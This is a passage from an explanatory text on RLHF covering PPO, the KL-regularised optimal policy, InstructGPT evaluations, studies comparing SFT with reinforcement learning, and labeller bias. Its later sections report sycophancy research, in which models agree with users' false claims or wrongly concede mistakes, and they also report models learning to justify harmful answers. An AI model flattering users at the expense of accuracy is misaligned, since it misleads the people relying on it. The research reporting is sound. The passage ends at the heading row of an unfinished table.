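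In the three-answer example, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its average score is −0.15. There is no KL penalty yet, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. The advantages are 1.15 for A, 0.65 for B and −0.85 for C. Averaged over the answers the policy samples, each logit changes by the step size times the answer's probability times its advantage. The table compares one such step, of size 1, with the step on a demonstration of A from the previous section:

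| Answer | Before | After a demonstration of A | After a step on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| B (acceptable) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| C (harmful) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The demonstration raises the probability of A faster, but only the scores raise the probability of B, because B is better than the policy's average answer. Once the average score catches up with B's score of 0.5, PPO may begin to lower B's probability.

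The steps also have to stay small, because the advantages describe the policy that generated the responses and become unreliable once the policy has changed much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the change with a clipped objective:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

For each token, $\rho_t$ is the probability under the updated policy divided by the probability under the policy that generated the response, and $A_t$ is the advantage. InstructGPT sets ε to 0.2, so for a token that had a probability of 0.20, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.24 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.16 if the advantage is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it still applies the full penalty when an update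 has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. With ε set to 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no limit on the size of the update, it was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of one task. Clipping only limits how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version, so many small updates could still add up to a large change. The KL penalty in RLHF restrains that larger change by penalizing the policy's total distance from the SFT model.

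InstructGPT's policies generated about 256,000 responses, roughly eight per prompt, in about 500 batches of 512. The researchers split each batch into eight parts and made one update on each. The reward model scored all of these responses, and no person had ranked any of them beforehand.

### The policy that would maximise the objective

Without the pretraining term, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation, which takes three steps. For a single prompt, the goal is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising

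$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Next, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

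Substituting this into the previous expression leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

With β at 1, the three answers have weights of 0.2 × e¹ = 0.544, 0.3 × e⁰·⁵ = 0.495 and 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.184. These add up to 1.222, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.15. The next table compares this policy with three others from the same example:

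| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C removed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 |
| Optimum | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Under this objective, always giving the best answer scores lower than not training at all, and the optimal policy still gives the harmful answer about one time in seven. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.35 and 0.03, so the harmful answer becomes much rarer. Doubling every score without changing β would have the same effect, because the formula uses only the ratio of reward to β.

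At the optimum, every answer has the same score after its penalty is subtracted. A scores 1 but has become 2.2 times as likely as before, so its penalty is 0.80. C scores −1 but has become less likely, so its penalty is negative, and subtracting it adds 1.20. A, B and C all end at 0.20. No answer is then better or worse than expected, so PPO would make no further changes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as tilting the reference policy towards responses with high rewards. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats it as a Bayesian update in which the reference model supplies the prior and the rewards are the evidence. In both descriptions, the result depends heavily on the starting model, and therefore on SFT. If A had started at 0.002 and C at 0.698, the optimum with β at 1 would raise A to only 0.007.

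Developers can't compute this policy directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches it by sampling, and according to the Bayesian paper, PPO and similar algorithms optimise approximations of the objective. InstructGPT probably stopped far from the formula's optimum. With β at 0.02, a one-point advantage in score would multiply the odds of one response over another by e⁵⁰, so the ideal policy would almost always give its top-scoring response. Training on 500 batches is very unlikely to take a model that far.

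### What happens to a rejected answer

RLHF already learns from bad answers in two of its stages. In the second stage, each comparison lowers the reward model's score for the rejected response by as much as it raises the score for the preferred one. In the third, PPO lowers the probability of any response that scores worse than expected. But the policy never trains directly on the responses that labellers rejected. Those responses affect it only through the reward model, and only when the policy generates something that the reward model scores in a similar way.

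Training a reward model first has an advantage over training directly on a fixed list of bad answers. The reward model can score mistakes that no labeller has seen, including new ones that appear as the policy changes, and PPO concentrates training on the mistakes the policy currently makes. But the policy learns from the score, not from the labeller's reasons. If a labeller rejected a response because it invented a fact, the reward model can learn that reason only from the text and the ranking.

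The policy also learns about a bad answer only in relation to other answers. Suppose that for some prompt it produces only C and a still more harmful answer, D, each half the time. A labeller ranks C above D, and the reward model learns scores of, say, −1 for C and −2 for D. The policy's average score is −1.5, so C is better than expected and PPO makes it more likely. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces C with probability 0.73, up from 0.50. Adding the same constant to both scores would not change this. The labellers may well have marked both responses as harmful in their yes-or-no answers, but the reward model was not trained on those answers. Labelling C as a negative example would add the information missing from the ranking, that C is itself harmful.

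The preferred answers matter as well. If PPO updates the original policy on a single sample of C, with its advantage of −0.85 and a step size of 1, the probability of C falls from 0.50 to 0.34. Most of that lost probability goes to B, which rises to 0.41, while the better answer A reaches only 0.25. Lowering the probability of a bad answer mostly raises the probability of answers that were already likely. A overtakes B only because the policy also samples A and B and the reward model scores A higher.

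The comparisons don't require anyone to write a good answer. InstructGPT's labellers ranked model-generated responses. Stiennon and colleagues also included human-written summaries in their comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry loss treats them like any other response. Ziegler and colleagues had no demonstrations for their experiments on style. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, had it continue passages from them, and asked labellers to choose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Human judges preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 such choices to those from the model before reinforcement learning at least 86% of the time.

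The labellers in that experiment judged only style. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference model partly replaced demonstrations. InstructGPT's reference model was trained with SFT on human-written answers, so those answers kept shaping the policy throughout reinforcement learning, through the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

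## What RLHF improved over instruction tuning, and what it did not

In OpenAI's 2022 evaluation, labellers preferred InstructGPT both to OpenAI's own SFT model, which was trained on labellers' demonstrations, and to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the public task collections FLAN and T0. Only the comparison with the SFT model tests what RLHF adds to good demonstrations, because the FLAN and T0 models were also trained on different kinds of request.

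### InstructGPT against two kinds of instruction tuning

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons a model won. All the models in this table have 175 billion parameters:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Win rate against SFT |
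|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, then comparisons | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | About 1 million public examples | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | About 1 million public examples | 26.8% |

The SFT model was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, without RLHF. At least 70% of the time, it beat the same base model given the same kind of training on a million public examples.

In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model offers a rough way to divide the lead over FLAN into two steps. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% against SFT means odds of about 2.8 to one in its favour, and FLAN's win rate of 29.8% against SFT means odds of about 2.4 to one in SFT's favour. On the logarithmic scale of a reward model's scores, the steps are 1.0 and 0.9, so nearly half of InstructGPT's lead over FLAN seems to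 come from better demonstrations. This is only an estimate, since the two steps would give InstructGPT a win rate of 87% over FLAN, not 78%, if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with no fine-tuning by a larger margin, choosing it 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

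### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarising a document, require the model to use only the information it has been given. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Ouyang and colleagues also report gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully. In their introduction, they say InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their detailed results they call the improvement small, though significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

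These comparisons are with GPT-3, so they combine the effects of SFT and RLHF and can't show that RLHF made the model more truthful than SFT alone had. If the SFT models invented facts less often than the RLHF models, as Goldberg's reader said, then RLHF undid part of SFT's improvement.

The toxicity results depended on the instructions. The researchers had the models continue passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and scored the continuations using an automatic toxicity detector and human ratings. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Making a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following harmful ones, and the rankings used in training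 had prioritized helpfulness to the user.

Labellers rated the SFT model the least toxic of all the models, but they also preferred it least and judged that its text followed on worst from the passage. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or degenerate continuations, which would contain little toxic language because they had little content. The result therefore doesn't establish that SFT is safer, but it does show that judging models by toxicity alone can favour a less useful one.

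RLHF did not reduce bias either. The researchers used pairs of sentences designed to expose stereotypes and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two. By this measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when instructed to be respectful. The measure counts any strong preference for one sentence as bias, even if that sentence isn't the stereotypical one. The researchers found no clear pattern, except that the instructed models favored one sentence more strongly.

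RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, though mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss.

### Method, data and judges

The 73.4% win rate is good evidence that labellers preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is a better method than imitation, because the two models differed in more than their training objective.

The RLHF model trained on rankings as well as demonstrations. Its training prompts were also much closer to the test prompts, which came from customers. Customers supplied only 11% of the SFT prompts, but 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the PPO prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation had no baseline for which labellers put the same time into writing more demonstrations on customer prompts, so the results don't show how much of the gap such demonstrations would have closed.

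RLHF also used more computing power than instruction tuning. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), and training the largest InstructGPT model took 60. That is about twelve times as much, but less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3's pretraining took.

The labellers who ranked the training responses also judged the final models. As a check, the researchers hired a second group that had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

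These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had just learned the tastes of particular individuals. But the new labellers came from the same vendors as the old ones, so they were probably similar people doing similar paid work. They were also not the customers who had written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe their held-out test as preliminary and call for work with broader groups of users.

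### Generalisation and diversity in later comparisons

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could sometimes follow instructions in French, and it could answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure it. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF helps a model handle requests unlike those it trained on. The study used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and GPT-4 in place of human judges.

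For summarisation, they trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models from the AlpacaFarm project and tested them on two unfamiliar sets of instructions: AlpacaEval, which collects requests from several public sources, and Sequential Instructions, which has requests with several steps that build on each other. RLHF beat SFT on every familiar and unfamiliar test set.

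A model may score higher on unfamiliar requests only because it is better overall, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how much each model's score dropped from familiar to unfamiliar requests. They describe the results as "mixed". The drops were similar for RLHF and SFT on news articles and AlpacaEval, but RLHF's drop was much smaller on Sequential Instructions, the hardest of the three tests.

They also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning. For each request, the SFT model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one. This beat plain SFT on both tasks, and it beat RLHF on summaries but not on instructions. Picking an answer doesn't change the SFT model, so a good part of RLHF's advantage over SFT can come from the reward model itself. The drawback is that the SFT model has to write 16 answers for every request.

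RLHF made summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though a third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Raising the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model, lowered both quality and variety. In early experiments on instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

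In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) extended this work to more methods and qualities. They started from an SFT version of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and trained it further with PPO, DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. A much larger Llama model judged most of the answers. Human annotators checked 1,920 of its judgements and agreed with 98.4% of those on safety and 84.8% of those on proactivity, which here means offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request.

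All the methods were about equally factual on familiar requests. On unfamiliar ones, SFT lost the most accuracy, while DPO and KTO did best. PPO and DPO scored highest on safety, and PPO best balanced concise answers with helpful refusals. Overall diversity scores were similar across methods, but responses were again more alike in meaning after preference training than after SFT.

The safety result warrants the same caution as InstructGPT's win rate. Janiak and colleagues added safety data when they trained with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, but the SFT model had apparently seen only general instructions. An SFT model trained on good refusals might have done much better. The comparison among the preference methods is fairer because they shared a starting point and a dataset, but it doesn't show an advantage specific to RLHF. DPO, which has no separate reward model, matched or beat PPO on factual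 accuracy and was one of the two safest methods.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training prompts. But they assume that the true reward is available and has a simple linear form, so the proof does not account for errors in the reward model.

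### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, based on experiments without human preferences. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks where a program can check the answer. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets.

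After training, the researchers changed something. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10, now counted as 11, 12 and 13. Directions such as "north" became "left" or "right". In other tests, they changed the colour of the cards or moved the navigation from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal computing power. The table gives success rates, except in the two rows on directions, which give the accuracy of individual steps:

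| What changed | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every comparison favours reinforcement learning, but much of the gap exists because SFT made performance worse. When the card values changed, reinforcement learning raised success by only three or four points. The city result shows the most striking gain, but all three of its figures are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that the test used only 18 routes.

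During reinforcement learning in this experiment, the model also got several attempts at each problem, with the checker's comments after each one. The gain depended heavily on this chance to revise. Success under the changed card values rose by about six points with ten attempts, but by only half a point with one.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed without SFT first, because the base model rambled and the checker could not score its output. But too much SFT made the model overfit to the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not then restore its performance under other rules.

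*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler cause for SFT's collapse. Every training example had the same instructions, so the model could learn the task without using them. The researchers tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told it to answer with numbers instead, but kept scoring it by the original words. It succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instruction.

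They then replaced the four words with different random words in each training example, and explained the words in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations with written-out reasoning. These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied words | 91% | 89% | 9% |
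| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied words | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the words fixed the failure to follow new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples of reasoning. SFT with both varied wording and reasoning examples beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test in Sokoban and the card game. An exception was a five-card version, where a Llama model solved 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

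This is a convincing explanation of why SFT failed in the original experiment, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning demonstrations from another model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they discarded every wrong solution, so the SFT model was imitating successful reasoning that reinforcement learning had helped to produce. The baseline was also weak in places. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles like those it had trained on, so beating it there is little evidence of SFT's strength.

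In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of training length by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning, then testing it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had become worse at some things, as earlier researchers had reported. After eight passes, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions was 63.3%, up from the base model's 44.1%, and its score on a coding test was 55.1%, up from 37.5%. Performance on many tests fell before it recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

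The recovery depended on the quality of the solutions and the size of the model. Training on lower-quality solutions cut the coding score to 20.4%, and smaller models gained little or got worse, apparently because they copied the length of the reasoning without its methods. Safety also declined. The models learned to justify answering harmful requests, for example by reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. The decline was much smaller when the researchers removed the long reasoning from the demonstrations.

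More training helped in Ren and colleagues' experiments but hurt in Chu and colleagues', probably because the demonstrations differed. When answers are short and the prompts don't vary, a model has little left to learn after the first few passes except the surface pattern, whereas it needs many passes to learn long reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples for models that handle images to bring SFT closer to reinforcement learning.

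The dispute has less bearing on RLHF than its slogan suggests, because none of these experiments trained models on human preferences. Chu et al. and Lin et al. used rewards from a program that checked answers for correctness, and Ren et al. compared SFT with an untrained base model. The experiments do weaken the case that imitation must generalise badly. For human preferences, the more relevant evidence is still the mixed result in Kirk et al. and the smaller loss of factual accuracy in Janiak et al.'s comparison.

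### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

It isn't obvious why a reward model should help. All the information it gives the policy comes from human comparisons, and the policy's new responses add no human judgements. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, ought to work at least as well, because going through another network can only lose information.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this argument. RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the optimisation is perfect and the reward model and policy can express exactly the same judgements. The paper then shows that, in practice, it helps to train a reward model first and optimise the policy against it, as RLHF does.

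Their experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and models from the Pythia family. The first model was trained with DPO on the human comparisons. The second wrote 25 new summaries of each post, which a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of the best and worst. Both started from the same SFT model and were trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. GPT-4o, used as the judge, preferred the second model. Adding a round of this second kind of training to the finished DPO model improved it further, with no new human data.

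Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Both methods used the same restraint from the reference model, so a stronger restraint could not explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimisation easier. A round of ranked samples still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single SFT model, so the reward model did not need an unusually varied set of comparisons either.

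The reward model was a better judge of summaries than the DPO policy, whose probabilities can also serve as scores. It was more accurate on comparisons like those in training and better at choosing among new summaries. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because judging a summary is a simpler skill than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simpler skill from limited data, and training on its rankings then narrows the search to policies that it scores highly.

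In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. If judging were as complex as writing, size should have mattered more. They don't claim to have proven that judging is simpler, only that this explanation has the least evidence against it. Kirk and colleagues' results also fit it. Their reward model was 75.8% accurate on comparisons of Reddit summaries and still 71.6% accurate on news summaries, so it generalised well to a new kind of text.

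The experiment compares two ways of using preferences, not RLHF with SFT on demonstrations. It explains why a reward model might get more out of a set of comparisons, but it doesn't show whether making those comparisons was a better use of labellers' time than writing more answers.

### Training on the model's own answers changes it less

Reinforcement learning may also disturb the model's other abilities less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions of each model with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. With SFT, the model reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost many of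 its old abilities, most severely when trained on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on-policy, meaning on responses the current model has just produced. It can only strengthen answers the model already gives, so the model tends to end up close to where it started. A demonstration may pull the model towards an answer it would hardly ever have given.

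In the three-answer example, suppose a task accepts A and B but rejects C. Of the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the original drops C and keeps A and B in the same proportion. If a demonstrator always writes A, SFT instead moves the model toward always answering A. That policy succeeds no more often than the first, but it is more than twice as far from the original.

To test whether distance was the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. A network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They measured how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. Across the training methods, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

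They also calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and after SFT on those labels the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. So the advantage came from the answers the model trained on, and SFT can have the same advantage if its demonstrations are close to what the model would have written anyway. They could calculate such demonstrations for the digit task, but nobody can for an open-ended request.

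Keeping a model close to its starting point does not solve every problem. Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT that did this, and the model followed changed instructions better than it did after ordinary SFT on answers, but varying the prompts helped more.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and Lai and colleagues had credited these negative examples for its better retention of old abilities. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on fixed data, and only one method in each pair lowered the probability of wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved old abilities better and changed the model less, including the one that ignored wrong answers. Negative examples therefore did not explain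 the reduced forgetting in these experiments. How much they help a model learn the new task or avoid harmful answers remains open, because the rewards measured only correctness.

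## How errors in human judgement reach the trained model

A reward model learns to predict which answer a labeller will choose, whether or not the choice is right. Random errors do limited damage, because they pull scores closer together without consistently favouring one kind of answer. When many labellers make the same mistake, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they wrongly prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common.

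### How often labellers agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where two people choosing at random would agree on half. A second group of labellers, who supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so careless contractors were probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

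Disagreement between labellers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the limit. Suppose that on every pair of answers, each labeller has an 84% chance of choosing the more popular one. Two labellers will then agree about 73% of the time, and a perfect reward model could predict 84% of their choices. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two labellers will still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model could predict more than about 73% of their choices.

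InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 70% to 72% of labellers' choices. This could mean that the models missed a good deal of what the labellers had in common, or that they learned nearly everything there was to learn. Collecting several labels on each pair would show which explanation is closer to the truth, but to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons.

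### One score for opposite preferences

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one, and nothing in the prompt shows which group the user belongs to. The Bradley–Terry model scores the blunt answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy with β at 1 gives the blunt answer 60% of the time, which matches the split among labellers. With β at 0.1, it gives the blunt answer 98% of the time. The reward model predicts the labellers' preferences correctly in both cases, but the second policy almost never gives the gentle answer that 40% of them prefer.

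If 60% of labellers always prefer the blunt answer and the rest never do, the reward model learns the same scores as it would if every labeller were undecided and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. The scores also don't reflect how strongly the minority objects. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the average preference may be the wrong target, and suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

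InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' own preferences also shaped the data, because they wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. For most of the project, the customers who supplied prompts came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. A customer's interests can conflict with those of the people who use its product, for instance if the customer wants to keep users on a platform as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups was the right one to consult.

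Better instructions can correct some of the labellers' errors, but they can also introduce new ones. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspect that labellers applied the instruction too readily and that the reward model learned to do the same. They propose deliberately collecting more examples on which the model fails.

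### Agreeable answers that are wrong

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, seems to come partly from the labellers' own judgement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

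To test whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparison data using 23 features, then predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also helped an answer win, so the labellers rewarded two qualities that conflict when a user is wrong.

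A second experiment tested that conflict directly, using 266 misconceptions. For each, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then compared it with truthful answers:

- Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time.
- A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time.
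- Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Optimising for approval can therefore make wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them.

The 95% figure measures a reward model's preferences, not people's, and a bare correction is not a very helpful answer. The crowd workers were not experts and had no internet access, so expert annotators, or ordinary ones with fact-checking tools, would probably have done better. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people and giving raters help, possibly from an AI system.

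They also estimated how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. They took 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and had different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth. The same reward model picked fewer sycophantic answers when the researchers added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation before scoring.

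Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in this table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable:

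| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and part of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The results weaken the explanation that people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. They also suggest that asking people which answer is better doesn't necessarily produce sycophancy, because the result depends heavily on who judges and what the researchers ask them to do. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, and optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour.

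### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it. As the section on InstructGPT showed, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$. The average of $g$ under that policy is therefore the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the reference model's own average of $g$ gives the change in the rate of agreement:

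$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the second form, $p$ is the reference model's probability of agreeing, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting responses. The covariance is positive, and sycophancy rises, exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Sycophancy changes little if the reference model already corrects the claim almost every time, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

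When the KL penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring responses count for more, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 3. Agreement then has the lower average reward, 0.3, but the outcome depends on β:

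| β | Average weight, agreeing | Average weight, correcting | Agreement after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
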